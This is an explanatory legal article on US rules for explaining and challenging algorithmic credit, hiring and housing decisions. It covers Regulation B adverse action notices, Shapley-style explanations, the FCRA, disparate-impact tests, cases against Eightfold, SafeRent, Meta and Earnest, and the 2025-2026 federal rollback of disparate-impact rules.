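Regulation B, the CFPB's rule under ECOA, requires creditors to give an adverse action notice when they refuse credit, turn down a request for a higher limit, or close or cut back an individual customer's account. They must also give notice when they offer much less than the applicant asked for, unless the applicant accepts the offer. A creditor is anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions. A firm that only supplies a scoring model usually doesn't have to give notice, so the lender has to get whatever it needs to explain its decision from that firm.

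The lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, or within 90 days of making a counteroffer that the applicant does not accept. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender must reply within 30 days. Lighter rules apply to loans to larger businesses.

Regulation B requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not omit a principal reason. If a lender refuses a car loan because of the car's age, it has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see what the car's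 age has to do with repayment. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

These rules long predate machine learning. In a traditional scorecard, an applicant earns a set number of points for each factor, so a lender can see where the applicant lost points. The commentary allows various methods of picking the reasons and describes two. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Even for a simple scorecard, the two methods can produce different reasons.

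### One refusal, followed through a model

Suppose an online lender approves applicants who score at least 620. Its model uses the share of their card limits that applicants are using, the number of accounts they opened in the past year, and the length of their credit history. Dana applies and scores 580. The lender compares her with a typical applicant who narrowly qualified with a score of 640, so it has a 60-point difference to explain.

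In this model, a short credit history like Dana's always lowers the score by 20 points. Heavy card use alone lowers it by 12 and several new accounts alone by 6, but the two together lower it by 40, because the model adds a further penalty for the combination. Machine-learning models often include interactions like this, which make it harder to say how much each input contributed.

The lender could start with the typical applicant and change one value at a time to Dana's, recording the points lost. It could also start with Dana and improve one value at a time, recording the points gained. A third method, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, switches the values to Dana's one after another in every possible order and averages the loss from each value. Card use lowers the score by 12 points if it changes before the new accounts and by 34 if it changes after them. Each case occurs in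 half of the orders, so the average loss from card use is 23 points.

| Input | Typical applicant | Dana | Points lost, changing one value of the typical applicant | Points gained, improving one value of Dana's | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 30% | 90% | 12 | 34 | 23 |
| Accounts opened in the past year | 1 | 4 | 6 | 28 | 17 |
| Length of credit history | 8 years | 2 years | 20 | 20 | 20 |

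If the lender states the two largest factors, the first method gives short credit history and heavy card use, in that order. The second gives heavy card use and too many new accounts, and the Shapley average gives heavy card use and short credit history. The model and the score are the same in all three cases. Lenders and vendors like the Shapley method partly because only its figures add up to the 60 points, but that does not make it the legally correct one.

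The lender then has to turn the numbers into words. "Balances too high in relation to card limits" describes what the model measured. The CFPB's sample form lists "Excessive obligations in relation to income", but that reason would be inaccurate here because the model didn't use Dana's income.

Correlated inputs can also change the reasons. Suppose the lender replaces its single measure of card use with two that nearly always move together, such as use across all cards and use of the largest card, and the new model gives each half the weight. Dana still scores 580, but the 23 points for card use are now split into 11.5 for each measure, behind short history at 20 and new accounts at 17. Card use was the main reason, and now it isn't in the top two. The lender can avoid this by grouping related inputs before ranking them, but someone has to decide which inputs belong together.

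Some versions of the Shapley method also fill in missing values with ones that usually accompany the known values. These versions can assign points to an input the model does not use because it is correlated with one the model does use. A lender that copied this result into a notice could cite a factor the model never scored, which the commentary forbids.

Each of these calculations is correct, but they answer slightly different questions, and the commentary does not specify which one a lender should ask. A lender could therefore try several methods and keep the one that gives the least awkward reasons. A bank examiner might detect this, but Dana would not, because she sees only the notice. She also would not learn that improving only one of the three factors would leave her below 620.

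### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

In May 2022 the CFPB published a circular, a statement to enforcement agencies of how it interprets the law, on lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB concluded that these lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that explanations produced afterward with a separate technique, as in Dana's case, only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to check that these approximations are accurate, which may not be possible for some models.

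Many lenders treated the reasons on the CFPB's sample form as a complete list and picked the nearest fit. In its second circular, in September 2023, the bureau said that a lender may not do this if the nearest fit does not accurately describe the principal reason. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of their spending would probably have to name the specific behaviour, not just "purchasing history".

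The two credit circulars added no new duties and did not bind courts. The CFPB has since rescinded a 2024 circular on hiring scores, as Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*. That does not settle whether the credit circulars still stand, so a lender should confirm their status before relying on either. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the circulars. Under ECOA, a statement of reasons is sufficient only if it contains the specific reasons for the action, and the CFPB's 2025 proposal to remove disparate impact from Regulation B would not change the notice rule.

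Withdrawing the circulars would still matter because the statute and the commentary are less precise than the circulars about approximate explanations and vague categories. A lender would have more room to argue that a rough category is specific enough. A rejected applicant can sue under ECOA for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but few people can tell from a plausible notice that its reasons are wrong.

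### Access and correction under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The FCRA applies to consumer reports. To qualify as one, information must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and be used, collected or expected to be used to help decide eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or a similar purpose. It must also come from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers in order to supply such reports to third parties. A credit bureau's score easily meets this definition, but a score that a bank calculates from its own records for its own use does not.

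Anyone who refuses a person credit, a job, insurance or a tenancy because of a consumer report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied the report. The person can then get a free copy of their file and dispute its contents. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. If a credit score played a part, the notice must include the score and the main factors that lowered it. Regulation B's commentary says that listing these factors does not replace giving the lender's own reasons, since the score may be only one thing the lender considered.

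Employers must also give the applicant a written disclosure in a document that contains nothing else (Fisher Phillips, 2026) and get the applicant's permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, they must provide a copy and a summary of rights, then wait a reasonable time before sending the final notice. The reporting agency must have the employer certify that it follows these steps.

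Correcting an error can still be hard. In *Panchenko v. Comenity Capital Bank*, a federal case in the Northern District of California, the plaintiff says an identity thief opened card accounts in his name while he was living in Ukraine. He found out after moving to the United States in April 2023, when the debt had already badly damaged his credit score. He disputed it without success, then sued.

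Agencies must also follow reasonable procedures to ensure the maximum possible accuracy, and this rule covers software errors. According to the plaintiffs in a Georgia class action, a coding error at a credit reporting agency changed some of the scores it sent out for about three weeks in spring 2022. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement on 17 August 2026. People harmed by such an error must show that the information was wrong, but they do not need to show bias or explain the algorithm. Showing that a prediction was wrong is harder. A hiring score of two out of five may be a poor judgement even if the facts behind it are correct, and the FCRA offers little protection against that.

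Much of the enforcement comes from private suits. A consumer can recover actual damages for a negligent violation, and between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful one without proving any loss, which adds up quickly in a class action. Two Supreme Court decisions limit these suits. In Safeco v. Burr (2007), the Court held that a company does not act wilfully if it followed a reasonable but mistaken reading of the law. TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) concerned software that had flagged people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers by matching only their first and last names against a government list. The Court allowed the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses to sue in federal court over the accuracy of those reports. The other 6,332 class members could not, because TransUnion had not sent the false flags to anyone.

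Large verdicts can also be overturned on appeal. *FCRA Ruling Previews Future Business Transaction Litigation* (Salisbury-Copper, Fouts and Khabiri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed an FCRA verdict of more than $140 million against the telecoms company CenturyLink. Public enforcement has not stopped altogether. In October 2025 a federal judge in California let a CFPB suit against a credit reporting agency proceed after the bureau amended claims that the court had earlier dismissed as filed too late (Orrick, *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed*, 2025).

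### Whether an AI hiring score is a consumer report

Eightfold AI sells software that ranks job applicants for large employers, including Microsoft, PayPal and Bayer. Two rejected applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and the case has since moved to federal court. They allege that Eightfold gathers information from social media, location data and online tracking, as well as from applications, and scores each applicant from zero to five on their likelihood of success. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes that Eightfold's profiles may also label people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert". The plaintiffs say employers often discard the lowest-ranked candidates before anybody reads their applications.

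The plaintiffs claim that Eightfold acts as a consumer reporting agency without following the FCRA's rules on disclosure, permission and disputes, and they add claims under a similar California statute. They do not allege discrimination, and Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* points out that this gives them an advantage because they do not have to prove the algorithm is biased. If a million applicants joined the class and proved willful violations, the minimum damages would be $100 million.

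Eightfold denies the allegations. Its spokesman told Reuters that the company uses only information from candidates and its employer customers and does not scrape social media. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case, arguing that the FCRA does not apply to software that analyses applicant-provided information for an employer's internal use.

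The plaintiffs should easily meet the first part of the definition, because a score that predicts success in a job bears on personal characteristics and helps an employer choose. The dispute is over whether Eightfold is a reporting agency. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) doubts that Eightfold evaluates information in order to supply reports to third parties, as the statute requires. It also raises the exemption for information only about a company's own dealings with the consumer.

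Earlier cases favour Eightfold. In Sweet v. LinkedIn, job applicants objected to a search tool that showed recruiters people who had worked at the same company as a candidate at the same time, without alerting the candidate to the search (Mintz 2015). A federal judge dismissed the claim in 2015, partly because LinkedIn's information came from members who had chosen to share it. In Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a reporting agency when it licensed underwriting software to lenders, because the lenders used the tool to evaluate borrowers. That decision binds the court hearing Kistler.

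The plaintiffs' best reply is that Eightfold does more than supply a tool. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* opposes the suit but accepts that it matters who gathers and analyses the information. An employer that feeds CVs into a program and gets a ranking looks much like the lenders in Zabriskie. If Eightfold adds data about the applicant from other sources and sends the employer a profile, it looks more like a background-check company. The CFPB's 2024 circular went further and said that a firm could qualify as a consumer reporting agency by collecting workers' data to train an algorithm that scores people for employers. National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) notes that the complaint cites the bureau's guidance on hiring scores. The bureau has since rescinded that guidance, so the plaintiffs have lost an official reading that supported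 them, although the statute has not changed.

The most contested fact is therefore where the data comes from. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so they have a fair chance of getting past this stage. Their task would be harder afterwards, when they would have to prove the scraping. Even if they win on the definition, Eightfold can argue under Safeco that its reading of the law was reasonable and that it owes no statutory damages.

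No ruling on any of this had been reported by 21 November 2026. Eightfold filed its last brief on 9 July, and the judge cancelled an August hearing, choosing to decide on the written arguments, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*.

A ruling for the plaintiffs would also affect employers, though none is a defendant. As Mondaq explains, the FCRA already sets out the duties that users of consumer reports have to candidates. If the scores are consumer reports, employers should have been sending notices when the software screened people out, weeks before the background check, which is when most human-resources departments plan to send them.

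If the plaintiffs win, applicants would get a copy of the report before the rejection and a chance to correct it, but the employer would not have to say why it rejected them. One news report (Kulp, 2026) overstates this gain by describing the plaintiffs' theory as the same principle that makes agencies tell people why their credit score dropped. The FCRA also lets an agency leave risk scores and predictors out of the file it shows a consumer on request, so applicants might depend on the employer's copy to see the score at all.

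### Who gets no reason under federal law

Job applicants are the largest group of people who may get no explanation. The federal employment statutes forbid discrimination but do not require a private employer to explain a rejection. An employer that builds its own model and runs it on the CVs it receives owes no FCRA notice either, because no outside agency has supplied a report. Starting in January 2027, Colorado's new law would require an explanation after an adverse decision, but a federal court has stayed its enforcement, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026).

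A landlord who rejects a renter because of a tenant-screening report must name the company that produced it, and the renter can then check the report for mistakes. The landlord does not have to say which item in the report led to the rejection, or whether a recommendation from the company's software decided it. If the landlord used only its own records and software, federal law requires no notice.

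Some borrowers also have no right to a statement of reasons. Regulation B's notice generally follows an application or a change to an existing account, so a person whom a marketing algorithm never shows a good offer has no decision to ask about. Someone who asks for a loan at 9 percent and accepts one at 14 percent has accepted a counteroffer, so the lender owes no statement of reasons. The FCRA may entitle that borrower to a notice that their credit report led to worse terms, but many lenders can instead send all applicants their credit scores, with general information about what the scores mean.

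Outside credit, insurance, work and housing, most people have no federal right even to a notice. A store that wrongly identifies a customer as a thief, or charges one shopper more than another, owes no explanation under either statute. These customers depend on the FTC to treat the practice as unfair or deceptive.

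## How disparate-impact law tests an algorithm in lending and housing

A lender can give Dana accurate reasons for refusing her and still break the law. Suppose it prefers applicants with long credit histories, and this excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. If the lender could predict repayment just as well without that factor, it could lose a disparate-impact claim even if it never thought about race.

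Disparate-impact liability comes from employment law. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), a North Carolina power company required new hires in its better-paid departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two general tests. These requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

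When Congress extended ECOA to race in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, with Griggs as a guide. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the credit rules, put this "effects test" into Regulation B the following year, and it stayed there until July 2026. For housing, the Supreme Court settled the question in Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), which held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

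### The three steps

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote the test into a rule in 2013. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) sets out its three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves that a practice has a discriminatory effect on people with a protected trait.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest.
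3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

The effects test in lending worked much the same way. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) summarises the old commentary, which allowed a practice with a disproportionate effect if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve "as well" by means with a less disparate effect.

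A disparity alone is therefore not illegal under either version. The plaintiff has to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity, and the defendant can then justify the practice. HUD (2026) overstated what the plaintiff gets from the first step when it proposed to scrap its rule, writing that the rule imposed "a presumption of unlawful discrimination when any variance in outcomes exists".

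### Finding the practice that causes the disparity

In Inclusive Communities, the Supreme Court stressed that a plaintiff who shows a statistical disparity must also identify the policy that causes it. The plaintiff, a Dallas group, had complained that Texas officials approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. After the Court sent the case back, the trial judge dismissed it in 2016 because the group had not shown which specific policy produced the pattern.

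A plaintiff can identify a scoring model as the challenged practice more easily than the discretion of a group of officials, because the model applies one formula to everybody. But the defendant will usually reply that Black and white applicants already differed in income, debt or savings, and that the model only reflects the difference. To answer this, the plaintiff needs to show which inputs or design choices widen the gap. The company treats that information as a trade secret, so the plaintiff normally has to write a complaint convincing enough to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing it.

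Plaintiffs also need to know the race of the people the model approved and refused. Mortgage lenders must report this, and much of the data is public. Most other lenders don't report it, and Regulation B generally forbids them to ask applicants about race, so analysts estimate race from surnames and addresses. This introduces errors that a defendant can attack. Tenant-screening companies publish no data comparable to the mortgage data.

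During the first Trump administration, HUD tried to make disparate-impact claims even harder to win. Its 2020 rule would have required plaintiffs to allege from the start that the policy was not needed for a legitimate objective. It also would have allowed a defence for policies intended to predict an outcome, if the predicted outcome did not differ between similarly situated people in different groups. A landlord's screening company could have used that defence by showing that its scores tracked real differences in missed rent. A federal court in Massachusetts stayed the rule before it took effect, and HUD reinstated the 2013 test in 2023.

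### Measuring the disparity

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants. One way to measure the gap is to divide the lower approval rate by the higher one, 42 percent by 60 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, and neither ECOA nor the Fair Housing Act contains it. New York City's audits of hiring software use the same kind of ratio.

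The other common measure is a significance test, which estimates how easily chance could produce the gap. For two groups with approval rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, and an overall approval rate p, the usual statistic is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The lender approves 51 percent of all 2,000 applicants. If race were unrelated to approval, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2.24 percentage points between two groups of this size. The actual gap is 18 points, about eight times as large, so z is about 8. Statisticians usually treat a z above 1.96 as significant, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. The Supreme Court used a similar standard of "two or three standard deviations" in discrimination cases in the 1970s.

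Here the two measures agree. They often don't:

| Approvals, higher group | Approvals, lower group | Ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 8.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.67 | 1.3 | Yes | No |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 | No | Yes |

The ratio and z lead to different conclusions here because the ratio measures only the size of the gap, while z also depends on the number of applicants. The landlord with 20 applicants from each group has the worst ratio in the table, but it would be 0.83 if he had accepted two more people from the group with the lower acceptance rate. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as his about one time in five. If his acceptance rates of 60 and 40 percent held for 200 applicants from each group, z would be 4, and chance would be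 a very poor explanation.

With 100,000 applicants from each group, by contrast, a gap of less than half a percentage point can be statistically significant. A large online lender will almost always have some significant disparity, so significance alone can't show that the disparity is large enough to matter in court. But the one-point gap in the table still means 1,000 fewer people in the lower group got a loan.

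The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98 percent of white applicants and 96 percent of Black applicants has an approval ratio of 0.98, far above four-fifths, but it refuses Black applicants twice as often as white applicants. For a product with high approval rates, comparing refusals may measure the disparity better.

The 1978 guidelines allow for these problems. Under them, a smaller difference can still be an adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not be if the numbers are small. A careful plaintiff will present both measures and, in a lending case, also compare applicants with similar qualifications. That comparison can mislead if it includes only applicants with the same score, because the score is the practice under challenge and holding it constant may make the disparity disappear.

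### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can build many models that predict repayment about equally well by choosing different inputs and weights. Some will have smaller disparities than others. Searching for a less discriminatory alternative means building such models, measuring the disparity and accuracy of each, and deciding which trade-offs the business can accept.

The lender in the example might find the following. The figures are invented, but the choices are typical.

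| Model | Approvals per 1,000, higher group | Approvals per 1,000, lower group | Ratio | Defaults per 1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 600 | 420 | 0.70 | 40 |
| Drop the default rate at the applicant's college | 590 | 470 | 0.80 | 41 |
| Add verified rent payments | 610 | 500 | 0.82 | 39 |
| Penalise disparity heavily in training | 570 | 510 | 0.89 | 46 |

Adding rent payments improves both columns, because some people with short credit histories have paid rent reliably for years. The lender could object only that the data are expensive or hard to get. Dropping the college default rate adds one default per 1,000 loans. If the lender tested each model on 10,000 loans, chance alone would typically shift a measured default rate of 4 percent by about two per 1,000, so the lender may be unable to tell whether the model has become less accurate. The heavily penalised model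 has the smallest disparity but adds six defaults per 1,000 loans, which would cost the lender $30,000 if it loses $5,000 on each.

Neither HUD's rule nor the old credit commentary specified how much accuracy a lender has to give up. On a strict reading of "as well", a single extra default might rule out an alternative, but a court that emphasised "reasonably" might accept a small loss of accuracy. The comparison is also less certain than the table suggests, because the lender has no repayment records for people it turned down and has to estimate how those approved by an alternative model would have paid.

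The online lender Upstart ran into this problem after agreeing with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model for fairness. The monitor found an alternative with smaller disparities for Black applicants, but Upstart disputed whether the loss of accuracy was acceptable. They still hadn't resolved the disagreement when the monitor published its final report in 2024. If a willing company and an independent expert can't settle the question with full access to the model, a plaintiff will have a hard time arguing it in court.

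In litigation, the plaintiff has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, which usually means getting the company's data and paying statisticians to rebuild its model. A company can do the same work at much lower cost by testing its model before using it. Lenders were pressed to do this mainly by examiners, but two bank regulators and the CFPB have removed disparate impact from their documents and examinations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026).

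### SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021. She had a housing voucher that would have covered part of her rent, and references showing more than fifteen years of on-time payments. The landlord's agent rejected her because SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, had given her a low score. She and another applicant sued in 2022 on behalf of Black and Hispanic voucher holders.

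The plaintiffs identified the practice they were challenging without having seen the model. They alleged that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and on debts unrelated to renting, and ignored the voucher, which guaranteed the landlord much of the rent. They argued that Black and Hispanic people are more likely to have weak credit and, in Massachusetts, more likely to use vouchers. A judge could follow the causal link without knowing the formula. The allegation about vouchers also implied a less discriminatory alternative, counting the voucher as income the landlord could rely on.

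SafeRent replied that it was not a landlord and made no decisions about housing. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the claim under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making housing unavailable because of race and does not limit that duty to landlords. The same month, after a trial over criminal-records screening the company did when it was called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, a federal judge in Connecticut decided the other way, holding that the landlord, not the screening company, made the decision. It is therefore still unsettled whether the Act covers software vendors, and much may depend on whether the vendor supplies information or recommends a refusal.

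SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. For five years, the company may not score or make recommendations about applicants who use vouchers unless independent experts acceptable to the plaintiffs validate the scoring model. The parties never litigated the business justification, so the case shows how to get a claim against an opaque score past the first hearing but not how to win one at trial.

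### Meta

The Justice Department's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, concerned software that decided who saw housing advertisements. HUD charged the company in 2019, and the department sued and settled on 21 June 2022. The department alleged that Facebook let advertisers choose audiences by protected traits and used an algorithm to find more people resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also alleged that even when an advertiser chose a broad audience, the delivery system picked which members saw the advertisement, partly by using traits such as sex and race. The department claimed both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

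Someone who never sees an advertisement has no refusal to complain about and no reason to suspect discrimination. Only the platform can measure the effect, and the settlement required Meta to do so. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, dropped its tool for finding similar customers and built a system to make the people who saw each housing advertisement more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it. By the end of 2023, for advertisements shown more than 300 times, Meta had to keep the difference between the two groups to 10 percent or less for sex in about 92 percent of them and for estimated race and ethnicity in 81 percent. An outside reviewer checked the results, and a court could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

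The company compared the actual audience with the one the advertiser had chosen. It therefore did not have to show advertisements to equal numbers of men and women, and an advertiser's choice could still leave some people out.

### Earnest

Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. She alleged that the company's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms. A graduate with a good salary could lose points because others from the same college had defaulted on their loans.

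The practice was unusually easy to identify because it was a single input, and it had an obvious alternative, which was to judge applicants by their own finances. Campbell also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, trained models on inconsistent human decisions, sent inaccurate adverse action notices and failed to test its models for disparities. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using the college default rate, test its models, keep written controls over them and report to the attorney general.

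Campbell relied on Massachusetts consumer-protection law as well as ECOA. She had investigative powers that a rejected borrower lacks, so she could find out what was in the model before making a public accusation. Her announcement came less than three months after the federal government began abandoning such cases.

### The federal retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025, declaring a policy of eliminating the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement, review their regulations and reassess pending cases and existing settlements that relied on such liability. The order's effect depended on what each agency could change without Congress.

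| Date | Agency | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Justice Department | Removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations |
| January 2026 | HUD | Proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule |
| April 2026 | CFPB | Removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July |
| June 2026 | Transportation Department | Removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations |
| July 2026 | Education Department | Ended its disparate-impact rule for schools |
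| September 2026 | Small Business Administration | Removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations |

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in any programme that receives federal money, such as a state benefits office, a public hospital or a university. The Justice Department published a rule rescinding its disparate-impact regulations on 9 December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Transportation and Education departments later rescinded theirs, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Interior, Agriculture and Labor departments made similar changes.

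These changes matter because individuals can't sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, as the Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001). Before the rescissions, a federal department could investigate a state whose fraud-detection software wrongly flagged Black claimants more often than others, and could threaten the state's funding. Once a department has repealed its rule, it can do this under Title VI only if someone can show intent to discriminate.

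HUD's proposal has less effect on the law itself. The agency argued that courts should decide how disparate impact works under the Fair Housing Act, particularly since the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). It wrote that its proposal would not "affect any rights or obligations". NCLA (2026), a legal group that opposes much agency rulemaking, went further in supporting repeal, arguing that the Act's words "because of" require a discriminatory motive. Five justices rejected that reading in 2015. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advised housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects whatever HUD does.

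Comments on HUD's proposed repeal closed on 13 February 2026. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by late November, though a landlord or tenant who relies on the 2013 test should check. Insurers were already challenging the rule in court, and their appeal had reached the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Mondaq's *HUD Proposes To Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026). Repeal would leave judges to settle details such as who has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. HUD has also said it will give priority to claims of intentional discrimination, so a tenant with a disparate-impact complaint is less likely to get a free federal investigation.

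National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Theories* reports that the FTC's commissioners have also promised, in a policy statement, to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims "in any context". They dropped the Khan-era position that discrimination can be an unfair practice under Section 5.

### The new Regulation B

The CFPB made the biggest change to lending law when it finalised its proposal as written, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. The new commentary forbids neutral criteria only where they act as proxies for a protected trait and someone designed or applied them intending to help or hurt people because of that trait.

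That exception does little about machine learning. A lender is liable if a manager picks a list of ZIP codes to keep out Black borrowers, but a model may lower the scores of applicants from the same ZIP codes because it finds that they predict default, without anyone having designed a proxy to exclude Black borrowers. A plaintiff would then have to show that the lender knew what the model was doing and kept it for a discriminatory reason.

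The CFPB defended the change mainly by pointing to ECOA's wording. It argued that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims where Congress referred to the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and Title VII has similar wording. ECOA only forbids creditors to "discriminate against any applicant" on a protected basis.

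Opponents answered that the justices in Griggs had used the phrase "on the basis of", which Congress then put into ECOA. They also argued that ECOA tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. The CFPB replied that intent comes in degrees.

The hardest precedent for the CFPB is another part of Inclusive Communities, where the Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's separate section on mortgages and other property transactions. That section forbids a company to "discriminate against any person" and does not mention effects. The CFPB distinguished that section from ECOA because the section's exemption for appraisers would be pointless without disparate-impact liability. ECOA's exemptions protect lenders that openly consider age or marital status, which would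 otherwise be disparate treatment.

This distinction is plausible, but it relies heavily on a provision Congress added to the housing law years after the original prohibition. Lower-court decisions offer little support to either side. The Ninth Circuit accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA in 1982, and the Fifth Circuit did so in a 1987 decision that the Supreme Court later vacated on other grounds, but neither court analysed the text closely. Two other appeals courts assumed that ECOA allows these claims without deciding the question. The current Supreme Court puts great weight on statutory wording and would probably side with the CFPB.

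Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May 2026. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs include SolasAI, whose software helps lenders find and reduce bias in credit models. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on 21 July. The plaintiffs' last brief is due on 22 December 2026 and the CFPB's on 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued separately in Boston on 29 October 2026.

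### Does disparate-impact law force lenders to balance groups?

The administration's main objection in principle is that disparate-impact law makes companies discriminate. A lender that fears a lawsuit checks its approvals by race. If it finds a gap, it changes its policy to close it, and has then made a decision because of race. Justice Antonin Scalia made this argument in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), writing that disparate-impact rules place "a racial thumb on the scales". The CFPB added that the Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids treating individuals differently by race, as the Supreme Court held when it ruled against Harvard's admissions policy in 2023. It said that interpreting ECOA narrowly avoids this conflict. It also worried that lenders would be unable to predict a new model's effect on each group and so would abandon models that could widen access to credit.

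Civil-rights groups and state attorneys general disputed nearly every step of this argument. They pointed out that the CFPB had given no example of a lender balancing its approvals in this way. The Harvard case concerned a university that considered each applicant's race when awarding a limited number of places. A bank that approves one more creditworthy borrower does not have to refuse another, and a lender can defend a disparity by showing that it needs the practice, so the law sets no quota. The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing while warning against numerical quotas.

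Ricci limits this danger, because an employer already risks a disparate-treatment claim if it discards a valid test to reduce a racial disparity. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well. The Court held that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

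How far the objection applies to algorithms depends on how the developer reduces the disparity. When Earnest dropped the college default rate, it changed the formula for every applicant, so an Asian or white graduate of a college with a high default rate benefited too. Earnest may have had a racial motive for examining the default rate, but the formula treated nobody differently because of race. Training a model with a penalty for racial disparity is an intermediate case, because the developer uses race, or an estimate of it, to choose the weights, but the finished model can still ignore an applicant's race. Meta's numerical targets come closest to what the administration describes, because its system uses estimated race to adjust who sees an advertisement.

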